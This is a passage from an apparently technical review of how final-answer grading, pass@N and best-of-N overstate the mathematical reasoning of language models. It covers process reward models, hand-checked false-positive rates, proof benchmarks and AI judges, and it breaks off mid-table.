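The evaluator was right about an error in 40 of the 90 cases (44%). Wang and colleagues excuse mistakes that a model corrects itself, so under their rules only the 32 solutions with uncorrected errors (36%) would be false positives. ProcessBench, which did not use this flag to select solutions, found faulty reasoning in 19% of right-answer solutions on MATH and 32% on OlympiadBench. A flag therefore seems to be some evidence of an error, but perhaps not much. The comparison is loose because the policy models differ and because the hand check covered only the first flagged step, so some of the other 50 solutions may have errors elsewhere. The larger evaluator is probably also more accurate.

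Answer accuracy fell when the step scores made up more than half of the combined score. This could be because the evaluator mistakenly flags sound solutions, which is a defect, or because it marks down flawed solutions with right answers, as it should. Answer grading penalises both equally, so developers can't use it to decide how much weight the step scores deserve.

### Reward models from 2026

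Several newer methods try to correct the training labels or rely less on them. Xie and colleagues have a language model read each Monte Carlo continuation. If the continuation reaches the right answer only by correcting the step being labelled, it no longer counts as evidence that the step is sound. The new labels agree with human ones on 67% to 71% of steps, up from 61% to 67%. Xie and colleagues then train the reward model in rounds, replacing any label that differs from the model's own score by more than a set amount.

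With the original labels, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.4 on ProcessBench and 71.5% on best-of-8. The corrected labels raised both scores, to 44.3 and 74.7%, and training in rounds raised both again, to 57.4 and 75.9%. However, the final best-of-8 score is only about equal to that of majority voting (75.8%). The correction would also miss an error like the one in sample 4, which no later step fixes.

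*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* combines a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of whole-solution labels. For each step t, its model estimates the probability $b_t$ that the step breaks a valid argument and the probability $r_t$ that it repairs a broken one. The probability $g_t$ that the argument is valid after step t is then

$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,r_t.$$

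Allowing repairs is consistent with the grading rules of Wang and colleagues. An ablation shows the same pattern that Zhang and colleagues reported. Removing the human step labels lowers the model's average best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 by only 0.2 points, from 74.4% to 74.2%, but lowers its ProcessBench score by 9.6 points. Had the developers looked only at best-of-N, they could have concluded that the step labels were nearly worthless.

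Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use no step labels at all. Their model estimates an error probability $e_t$ after each step and combines these into one estimate for the whole solution:

$$E = \sum_t w_t e_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(e_t/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\tau)}.$$

The steps that look worst get the most weight, and the setting τ controls how much more they get than the others. Training pushes E towards 1 for solutions with wrong answers and towards 0 for those with right answers. The method therefore assumes that a right answer means every step was correct, which is false for solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the training signal noisy and say that their method still does worse than training on human step labels. Their 7-billion-parameter model scores 40.2 on ProcessBench, against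 27.8 for one trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same data, and also does slightly better on best-of-N (an average of 55.2% against 53.8%).

The papers on all three 2026 methods report best-of-N results as final-answer accuracy and measure error detection separately on ProcessBench. Neither measurement shows how many of the selected solutions would be judged correct when checked by hand. ProcessBench tests a reward model on a fixed collection of solutions, which may not include the few flawed solutions that the model overrates and therefore selects when N is large.

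## How far does pass@N overstate what a model can solve?

Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of N samples has the right final answer, so one lucky sample is enough. On grade-school problems this hardly matters, because a model that finds the right answer nearly always finds a sound solution too. On AIME the overstatement can be large. In one study, a small model's pass@1,024 was 58%, but more than half of the problems counted as solved had no solution with acceptable reasoning.

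### Why one sample matters so much

A single flawed solution with the right answer is enough for a problem to count as solved in automatic pass@N, whereas in best-of-N the reward model must also score that solution higher than all the others. For the hard problems in the earlier two-group example, automatic pass@N is 94% at N = 256, while manual pass@N, which requires at least one sound sample, is 23%.

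Pass@N can be accurate even when a high share of samples is flawed. Suppose that nine in ten of the right answers to a problem come from flawed reasoning. Fifty right answers will then include at least one sound solution 99.5% of the time, so the problem should count as solved. Pass@N overstates what a model can solve only when it counts problems whose right answers all come from flawed reasoning. To check a pass@N curve by hand, graders therefore have to search each problem's right answers for a sound solution. Grading only one right answer per problem would make the curve look less accurate than it is.

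### What guessing alone would score

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random is right one time in a thousand, so its pass@N is 1 − 0.999^N.

| N | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@N from uniform guessing | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 22.6% | 64.1% | ~100% |

A pass@1,024 of 60% on AIME is no evidence of skill unless someone reads the solutions, whereas a single-sample score of 10% is strong evidence.

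Real models guess better than chance. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, a model answered without any reasoning, and its 64 most probable answers included the right one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, a random list of 64 different answers would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

The study suggests that the model may remember many of these answers from its training data, but some could be educated guesses. One AIME 2024 problem is to count the whole numbers up to 2024 with a certain property, and the answer is 809. The model's candidates include 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024, along with 808, 809 and 810. The study's main argument against guessing is that the model did about as well on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or functions. But some OlympiadBench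 answers are as simple as 2, so this does not rule out guessing.

Repeating answers lowers a model's chance of hitting the correct one by luck. A thousand or so uniform guesses cover about 640 different answers, while a model that keeps making the same mistake may try only a few dozen. Uniform guessing therefore shows why scores at large N need caution, but it doesn't set a minimum score for a real model or estimate how much of its score is luck.

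### Ten thousand samples

Brown and colleagues produced the best-known long pass@N curves. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. Coverage c rose smoothly enough that they could often fit it with

$$\log c \approx aN^b,$$

where a and b are constants for each model and task. They took this as a sign that scaling laws exist for computation at answering time. The smoothness says nothing about the reasoning, though, since the curve for uniform guessing is smooth too.

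On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best of three selection methods (majority voting, best-of-N and reward-weighted voting) improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Selection failures explain part of the 57-point gap at 10,000 samples, especially since the reward model was a general one with 8 billion parameters. The rest may come from problems for which none of the samples contained a sound solution.

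The upper end of the curve may overstate what the model can solve. Iyengar found in the same samples that the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Yet coverage of 98.4% means that 126 problems count as solved, including at least 42 of those 44. Pythia-160M, an even weaker model with 160 million parameters, gets 0.27% of MATH samples right, but its coverage reached 57% with 10,000 samples. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, like the 7, 3 and 6 in the marble, cube-root and superfactorial problems. A model that produced each of those numbers once in a thousand tries would almost certainly hit the right one within 10,000.

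The best evidence that the pass@N curves are largely real comes from Brown and colleagues, who checked by hand 105 GSM8K solutions in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached the right answer. They read three solutions per problem and grouped the problems by how often the model got them right.

| Share of samples with the right answer | Solutions read | Sound | Flawed | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
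| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding the problem with the wrong answer key, 96 of 102 solutions were sound. The result for whole problems, which is what matters for pass@N, is even better. Given how the six flawed solutions were spread over these groups, at least 33 of the 34 problems had a sound solution among only three that reached the right answer.

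On the problem whose answer key is wrong, the 70-billion-parameter Llama never matched the key in 10,000 attempts. This was the only GSM8K problem it "failed". Given many attempts, the smaller model did match the key, and so got credit for a wrong answer.

It is less clear that this result extends to harder problems. Right answers on MATH more often come with flawed reasoning, and Brown and colleagues did not read any MATH solutions. However, they ran the same experiment on 130 MATH problems translated into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Coverage again rose with more samples, and with enough samples both Llama models solved more problems than GPT-4o did in a single attempt. Repeated sampling can therefore find valid proofs that a model rarely produces. But formal proofs are a different task, so this doesn't show how many of the 42 rarely solved MATH problems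 had sound solutions.

### Hand checks on harder problems

Some direct evidence comes from a dispute about training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes many solutions, an answer checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@N to test whether this training teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Lucky guesses could have distorted the result, so they read solutions to the problems their models solved least often.

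They selected the GSM8K problems that each model answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of samples. The original model, or *base model*, had 25 such problems and produced a sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model also had 25 and produced a sound solution to 23. This agrees with Brown and colleagues' finding and extends it to rarer successes.

For AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They had a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer each of the 30 problems repeatedly without reasoning, and dropped the 12 it got right occasionally but rarely. On seven of the remaining problems, the base model had a success rate below 5%. One was too ambiguous to judge because the solution skipped steps, but the model produced a sound solution to five of the other six. The trained model produced a sound solution to four out of six.

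These results are encouraging but weak evidence. Five out of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The filter also removed the problems on which pass@N is most likely to be wrong, so the check cannot show how much guessing inflates the score on all 30.

The standard for a sound solution was also fairly lenient, judging by an example that Yue and colleagues print as correct. All 900 residents of a town own candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a spade. Exactly 437 residents own two of these things and 234 own three. How many own all four? Adding up the owners gives 2,024, which counts some residents more than once. If X residents own all four, then

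$$900 = 2024 - 437 - 2\cdot 234 - 3X,$$

and X = 73. After two failed attempts, the base model sets up this equation, but it adds the owners up to 1,924 and replaces 437 + 468 with 805 instead of 905. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the difference is still 1,119 and the answer is still 73. The method is right, and many teachers would give most of the marks. Wang and colleagues would probably call it a false positive, because their rules count calculation errors even if another error offsets them.

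### Pass@N against best-of-N on AIME

Wang and colleagues compared pass@N with best-of-N on all 90 of their AIME problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct and the 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model. Pass@N was far higher under automatic grading, but the gap was much smaller under manual grading because removing false positives lowered pass@N more. They report these results only in a chart.

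Comparing manual pass@N with manual best-of-N could settle how much a better reward model would help. Every problem that best-of-N solves soundly has a sound solution among its samples, so manual pass@N can't be lower than manual best-of-N. The difference between them is the share of problems where the samples included a sound solution but the reward model chose an unsound one. If that share is small, most of the apparent room for improvement under automatic grading isn't real. Wang and colleagues draw this conclusion, arguing that the policy model limits the result because it often produces no sound solution.

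Wang and colleagues never explain how they calculated manual pass@N. The published paper refers to an "oracle" reward model that can detect false positives across all responses, which suggests that a problem counted as solved if any of its samples was sound. That would be the right definition. But an earlier version of the passage has "state-of-the-art" in place of "oracle", which would describe a real reward model choosing among the responses.

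The annotators might instead have read one solution with a right answer per problem. This would have been much less work, but it would miss sound solutions elsewhere among the samples and make manual pass@N too low. They might also have read until they found a sound solution. On easier problems, this would usually mean reading only one or two. Hard problems would take far more work, because the annotators would have to reject every solution with a right answer before concluding that none was sound. Until the method is known, the direction of the result is believable, but its size is not a reliable guide to how much could be gained from better selection.

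### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Yue and colleagues found that trained models do better than their base models with one sample but worse with many. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others. Single-sample accuracy rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They saw the same reversal in several model families and sizes, and concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but reduces the number of problems it can solve overall.

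False positives could create the same pattern. Training makes a model's answers less varied, so the trained model tries fewer different answers in 256 samples and has fewer chances to guess the right one. Some of the base model's advantage at large N could therefore come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues tested part of this explanation by raising the randomness of the trained model until its output was about as varied as the base model's. The trained model still fell behind, so variety accounts for only some of the difference.

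Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@N is the wrong measure for this question. Their alternative, *CoT-Pass@K* (K is their name for N), counts a sample only if its final answer is right and a judge approves its chain of thought. It uses the same formula as pass@N, but c counts only the samples that meet both conditions.

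The judge was an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, which read each solution several times. Wen and colleagues report results for three rules: at least one reading approves the solution, most do, or all do. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@N as N grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every N up to 1,024. Its lead was larger on AIME 2025, which the base model can't have seen in training.

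The effect was weaker on other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, an easier competition, the base model soon found solutions that the judge accepted. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training did not improve results. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because DAPO trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

They also offer a proof that rewarding right answers encourages sound reasoning. Let u be the share of samples with sound reasoning, and let α and β be the chances that a sound and an unsound sample, respectively, reach the right answer. Training raises the probability of samples with a positive *advantage*, which is a sample's reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation σ. On average the advantage is

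$$\frac{(1-u)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound samples}, \qquad -\frac{u(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for unsound ones}.$$

Training favours sound reasoning as long as sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does (α > β). For example, suppose 20% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning (u = 0.2), and the answer is correct in 90% of those solutions (α = 0.9) but only 10% of the rest (β = 0.1). The average normalised reward is then about +1.46 for sound solutions and −0.36 for unsound ones.

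But the second average combines two groups of unsound samples. Most have wrong answers, and training discourages them. The rest have right answers and get an advantage of +1.69, the same as sound samples with right answers. The proof therefore explains why sound reasoning can become more common overall, but not why false positives should become rare. In their own training run, Wen and colleagues found that many solutions to easy problems were still flawed after the model had learned to get nearly all the answers right.

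Neither side has settled the question. Yue and colleagues' hand checks show that base models often produce at least one sound solution to problems they rarely solve, but the checks cover few problems and leave out those with guessable answers. Wen and colleagues cover every problem, but for only one pair of models, and their result depends on a judge whose errors also accumulate with N. If 50 solutions to a problem reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of accepting each one, it will accept at least one 92% of the time.

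The strongest evidence for Yue and colleagues' view comes from programming, where they found that the curves cross in the same way. Their benchmarks included HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the original versions, so a program is very unlikely to pass by luck. False positives therefore can't easily explain the base model's advantage on these benchmarks, though they may explain it on AIME.

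### Miracle steps

*Curing "Miracle Steps"* gives the clearest figures for how far pass@N can overstate results on AIME. The researchers mainly studied Qwen3-4B-Base, which they trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. Four annotators read the model's solutions to problems from AIME 2024, MATH500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, and sorted the false positives into six kinds.

| Kind of false positive | What the solution does | Count |
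|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Checks n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Suddenly states the right result after confused or invalid steps | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
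| Irrelevant errors | Gets x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these kinds are much more serious than others. A forgotten check that x is not zero is often easy to add, but a miracle step leaves no valid argument to fix. Miracle steps also seem to have a different cause. When the model answered without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most probable answers on 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds. This fits the idea that the model already had the answer and wrote the reasoning around it, though the study acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

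To measure the effect on pass@N, the researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro judge the reasoning of each solution with a right answer. *Verified Pass@N* counts a problem only if at least one solution has both a right answer and reasoning that the judge accepted, so it is the same kind of measure as CoT-Pass@K. On AIME 2024, ordinary pass@N kept rising with more samples, while Verified Pass@N seemed to level off at around N = 64. Most of the later gains therefore came from problems for which the model had found the right answer but no argument that the judge accepted.

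The researchers then trained the same base model with a different reward. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a marking scheme, or *rubric*, for each training problem, and a smaller model used it to score whole solutions from 0 to 10. The table compares the two trained models on AIME 2024 at N = 1,024. The first and last rows are calculated from the study's other figures.

| | Trained on final answers | Trained with rubrics |
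|---|---|---|
| Pass@1,024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@1,024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Gap (points) | 31.2 | 21.3 |
| Share of "solved" problems with no accepted solution | 54% | 25% |

The model trained on final answers has a lower pass@1,024 than the 64.1% that uniform guessing would get. Its single-sample accuracy is far above one in a thousand, so it is not guessing uniformly, but we could not tell that from its pass@1,024 alone.

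Gemini wrote the rubrics and also judged the results, so the rubric-trained model may have learned to write answers that Gemini rates highly. The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. Ordinary pass@1,024, which doesn't depend on Gemini's assessment of the reasoning, also rose by 26 points. At least part of the improvement must therefore come from something other than learning to match Gemini's preferences.

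Rubric training cut the number of miracle steps by 71%, from 175 to 50, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The study attributes the rise to longer, more detailed solutions, where small slips are more likely. Wang and colleagues would excuse some of these slips, so under their rules the gap remaining after rubric training would probably be somewhat smaller.

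## Does the gap remain in newer reasoning models?

The gap remains in newer reasoning models, but its size varies widely between them, and it is smaller in some of the strongest. Wang and colleagues graded solutions from policy models that date mostly from 2024 and write short ones, apart from the small check on a DeepSeek model that reasons at length. Researchers have since graded thousands of written solutions from newer reasoning models. None of these studies measures both automatic and manual accuracy up to N = 256, so any claim about how the gap changes with N in a current model is still an extrapolation.

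### Right answers without valid proofs

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs by six reasoning models on 1,010 competition problems. The judges had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each judge is wrong about 5% of the time.

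Most of the problems ask for a proof, but 112 come from 2025 competitions, including AIME, that check only a final answer. For these, Dekoninck and colleagues kept only solutions with the right answer, and the judges then checked the reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Roughly a third of o3's right answers therefore lacked a valid proof, compared with less than a tenth of Gemini's. With around 100 solutions per model, that difference is too large to be chance, and automatic answer checking does not detect it.

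Harder problems again had a larger share of invalid proofs, and geometry had the largest share of any subject. The sampling may have raised these rates a little, because Dekoninck and colleagues had a model try again when it got the answer wrong. Problems that the model rarely solves therefore count for more than they would with one sample each.

These rates don't show whether reasoning models are better or worse than the 2024 models. The small Qwen model's rate on AIME was 16%, between Gemini's and o3's, but the problems, instructions and graders were all different.

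Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the whole collection, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 generated 109 of those.

### Selection that survives human grading

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested best-of-N with human grading of the selected proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem, taken from the USAMO (the final round of the American olympiad) and the shortlists for the IMO and the Balkan olympiad. The same model then chose one, in one of four ways:

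- It classified each proof as correct or incorrect, and the system submitted any proof classed as correct.
- It gave each proof a score from 0 to 7, and the system submitted the highest.
- It compared proofs two at a time in a knockout tournament.
- It compared every proof with every other, and a statistical model turned the results into ratings.

A single proof was correct 26% of the time. The standard methods, which judge each proof separately, raised this to 36%, and ranking by comparison raised it to 47%. These figures appear to come from the 60 problems for which people graded all eight proofs. At that size, 47% is about 28 problems, so the exact gains are uncertain. On a larger set of 134 problems, the full round of comparisons improved on a single proof by 17 percentage points.

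The gains are good evidence that selection can find better reasoning. A random choice among the eight proofs would be correct 26% of the time, and generating more proofs would not change that rate. The human judges required a valid proof, so picking out plausible answers would not have been enough.

But the experiment didn't measure accuracy with automatic answer checking, so it can't show how much of an ordinary best-of-N gain is real. It also stopped at eight proofs. Judging proofs one by one stopped helping after about five, while comparing proofs with each other was still improving results at eight. Dorner and colleagues proved that we can infer little about N = 256 from results at such a small N.

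### Inequalities and longer reasoning

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested whether more computation closes the gap. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 original test problems written by olympiad medallists. Each problem turns an inequality proof into a question with a short answer, either the best constant in an inequality or the correct sign between two expressions.

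One of their training examples asks, in different letters, for the largest C such that, for all real p, q and r,

$$\sqrt{(1-q)^2+p^2}+\sqrt{(1-r)^2+q^2}+\sqrt{(1-p)^2+r^2}\ \ge\ C.$$

Setting p = q = r = ½ gives 3√2/2, which is the right answer. A model can try that one symmetric point, guess that it is the minimum, and stop without proving that no other point gives less. The proof follows from Minkowski's inequality, by which the left side is at least $\sqrt{x^2+(3-x)^2}$ with x = p + q + r. This bound is smallest at x = 3/2, where it equals 3√2/2.

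Five AI judges grade each solution. One checks the final answer, and the other four look for conclusions drawn from a few special cases, gaps in logic, improper rounding and wrong arithmetic. A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes all five. On 80 solutions that people had labelled, the judges' average F1 score (which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms) was 0.93, though the arithmetic judge scored only 0.80.

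In the first results, OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer to 62.5% of the problems but a fully correct solution to only 8%. For xAI's Grok 3 mini, the figures were 71.5% and 6%. Logical gaps were the most common fault. Larger models gave more right answers but hardly more fully correct solutions.

Sheng and colleagues then varied how many tokens a model could use for its reasoning and answer. For some models, the share of fully correct solutions rose at first but then levelled off, for instance beyond 20,000 tokens. The share for o1 stayed at 8% from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens. The public IneqMath leaderboard includes later models, up to August 2025, and often lists the same model with two token limits. The last column here is calculated from the other two percentages.

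| Model | Token budget | Right answer | Fully correct | Right answers with a rejected step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 10,000 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o1 | 40,000 | 68.0% | 7.5% | 89% |
| o3 | 10,000 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |
| o3 | 40,000 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10,000 | 7.0% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30,000 | 68.0% | 43.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 10,000 | 36.5% | 28.0% | 23% |
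| GPT-5 | 30,000 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 29% |

For o3, Gemini and GPT-5, a larger token budget produced many more fully correct solutions, but it also raised the share of right answers whose solutions contained a rejected step. The leaderboard has ten models with one run at 10,000 tokens and another at 30,000 or 40,000, and this share rose for nine of them. This is probably because a small budget cuts the model off on hard problems, so its right answers come mostly from easy ones. Extra tokens would then increase the proportion of right answers that come from harder problems, as extra samples do in the two-group example. But the experiment varied the length of a single attempt, so it does not test best-of-N.

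The gap narrowed much more with newer models than with larger budgets. GPT-5 gives the right answer about as often as o1 but produces nearly six times as many fully correct solutions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between right answers and sound reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models, whereas earlier work found that it grew with model size. But progress has been uneven. Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, has the highest answer score on the leaderboard (76%) but gives fully correct solutions to only 8% of problems.

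I would not apply these percentages to AIME, because a symmetric guess often gives the right answer to an inequality problem, and the judges reject rounding that a grader of numerical problems might allow.

### Systems trained to write proofs

If final-answer rewards encourage false positives, rewarding the proof itself should help. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a verifier on experts' grades to score a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. A verifier trained only to match the grades could report nonexistent errors and still give the right grade, so they trained another model to check that the reported errors are real. The proof-writing model's reward was weighted 76% on the quality of its proof and 24% on how accurately it assessed that proof.

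To solve a problem, the system starts with 64 proofs and has the verifier examine each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 best and writes eight new proofs from each, using a different verifier report for each new proof. It repeats this up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 examinations. The system can therefore write more than 8,000 proofs for one problem.

Human experts graded the top-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 examinations. So heavy selection can produce proofs that experts accept, at least when training and selection both target the proof. It is unclear how much the search added, because Shao and colleagues report no expert grades for single attempts at the same problems.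 They show that the best of 32 proofs scores higher than the average one, but their own verifier assigned those scores.

Other olympiad results have improved just as quickly. In *Proof or Bluff?*, a 2025 evaluation of proofs for that year's USAMO, the best model averaged less than 25%. Enterprise DNA reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, although a jury of three AI models did the grading. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at IMO 2025, and that a model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved the first perfect score by an AI in July 2026.

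Some of these scores probably depend on selection. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* notes that olympiad systems often write several solutions and grade them to choose the strongest. The IMO's president said the organisation could not validate the methods, including the amount of computation used, so it is unclear from the 2025 scores how much selection contributed.

Experts have also graded work beyond olympiad level. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), they marked university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Proofs that follow a standard method were nearly all correct. In mathematical analysis, many proofs were almost correct and the average mark was often around 0.88 out of 1, but fewer proofs reached the pass mark of 0.9. In June 2026, Nature reported on First Proof, a test in which mathematicians formally graded AI answers to research-level problems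 that were not in the training data.

Leading AI systems now produce proofs of research results that a proof checker verifies line by line. A gap under answer-only grading is therefore a fault in how a benchmark measures solutions, not a limit on what AI can prove. A model that can prove a research theorem may still submit a right answer with a bad argument on a competition problem.

### Final-answer problems in 2026

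*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest 2026 evidence on ordinary benchmark problems. It tested 13 recent models on 382 hard problems with final answers and required a complete written solution. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, checked the answer and then whether the solution justified every step.

GPT-5.6 Sol passed both checks on 93.4% of the problems. Its automatic accuracy can't exceed 100%, so at most 6.6% of its right answers failed the completeness check. That leaves much less room for false positives than o3 had a year earlier. The true false-positive rate could be higher, because the AI judge is somewhat lenient. In a test on 200 solutions, it accepted ten incomplete ones and rejected three sound ones.

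The gap across all the models seems to be much wider. Checking only the answer agreed with GPT-5.4's verdict on the full proof for 73% of the same 200 solutions, compared with 91.5% for the two checks together. Most of the other 27% presumably had correct answers but inadequate proofs, since a valid proof rarely ends in a wrong answer. If so, automatic accuracy overstated the share of sound solutions by up to 27 points, about as much as it did for o3.

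These results come from single solutions, so even a strong model's rate could be higher on problems it solves only after many attempts.

### What the model thinks and what it writes

For a reasoning model, the false positive rate also depends on whether the grader reads the private chain of thought or the written solution. The written solution can omit a step from a sound chain of thought, or it can give a confident but invalid proof of an answer that the model guessed from a few cases in its chain of thought.

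Petrov and colleagues grade only the written solution, because that is what a user sees and because companies don't release the full private reasoning of closed models. They also found that the write-up affects accuracy. When they told the models to be as brief as possible, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 31.7 points, to about 62%, and the median drop across 11 models was 10.9 points. Petrov and colleagues attribute the losses to solutions that skipped important steps or asserted them without proof.

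If the one-line instruction in the prompt left GPT-5.6 Sol's final answers unchanged, it raised the model's rate of right answers with incomplete solutions from at most 6.6% to between 34% and 38%. That increase would be about as large as the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, even though GPT-5.6 Sol's mathematical ability was the same in both runs.

Some of o3's invalid proofs may therefore be poor write-ups of sound reasoning. Gemini models tend to spell out their reasoning, and Petrov and colleagues estimate that Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions are 3.5 times as long as they need to be. If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote similarly, that could explain part of its advantage over o3, though this is a guess. Length is clearly not essential, since GPT-5.6 Sol's normal solutions are among the most concise and also the most often complete.

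The distinction also matters for best-of-N. If the private reasoning is equally good in all N samples and only the write-ups differ, a reward model that scores complete write-ups higher would raise manual accuracy without selecting better mathematics. Asking the reasoning model to fill in the missing steps of one solution might then work just as well as drawing more samples.

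## Can an AI judge replace the human grader?

AI judges can't yet replace people for counting false positives on hard problems. A false positive is a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Current judges often accept these solutions, though they reject most wrong answers. Some judges are also stricter than others, and a judge's errors vary with the model whose solutions it grades.

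An AI judge is attractive because it saves labour. Hand-grading a single best-of-N curve on 90 AIME problems, with N doubling from 1 to 256, means reading up to 810 solutions. Each further policy model or selection method adds up to 810 more.

### An early test on 453 solutions

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o as judges. The test set was 453 human-labelled solutions from their experiments at N = 256. They prompted each judge to check every step, ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, and output only "True" or "False".

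They scored each judge by how well it found false positives. *Precision* is the share of the solutions flagged by the judge that people also called false positives, and *recall* is the share of all false positives that the judge flagged. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Wang and colleagues publish the scores only as a chart. They conclude that the two open models struggled to find errors and that even GPT-4o's performance was unsatisfactory.

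A low F1 score can partly reflect how rare false positives are. Suppose a judge catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of sound solutions. If 160 of 1,000 solutions with correct answers are false positives, the judge flags 128 of those and 84 sound ones, so its precision is 60% and its F1 score is 0.69. If 500 of the 1,000 were false positives, the same judge's F1 score would be 0.84. F1 scores from collections with different false positive rates are therefore not comparable.

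These were also 2024 models, and having to give a one-word verdict probably left them little room to work through the steps. Newer judges reason at length before they answer.

### Planting errors to see what a judge notices

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested newer judges by planting errors in solutions. They were examining CoT-Pass@K, Wen and colleagues' measure, which counts a sample only if its answer is right and a judge approves its reasoning. They gave the judges that measure's own prompt, with its instructions to put strong emphasis on the reasoning and to report errors even if the final answer is correct.

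They started with 720 right-answer solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models. The problems came from AIME 2026 (in English, Turkish and Portuguese), the 2026 Turkish olympiad and Portuguese school exams. A program then made four damaged copies of each solution:

- In one copy, it changed a single number near the middle of the reasoning, for example by one or two or by swapping two digits.
- In another, it deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the final answer back at the end.
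- In a third, it changed only the final answer.
- In the last, it replaced the right answer with the same wrong number everywhere it appeared, so that the reasoning seemed to support it.

Three AI judges each graded all 3,600 versions three times, and the majority verdict counted. One judge was R1-distill, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues had used. The other two, DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, were larger open models.

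| Share of solutions accepted | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
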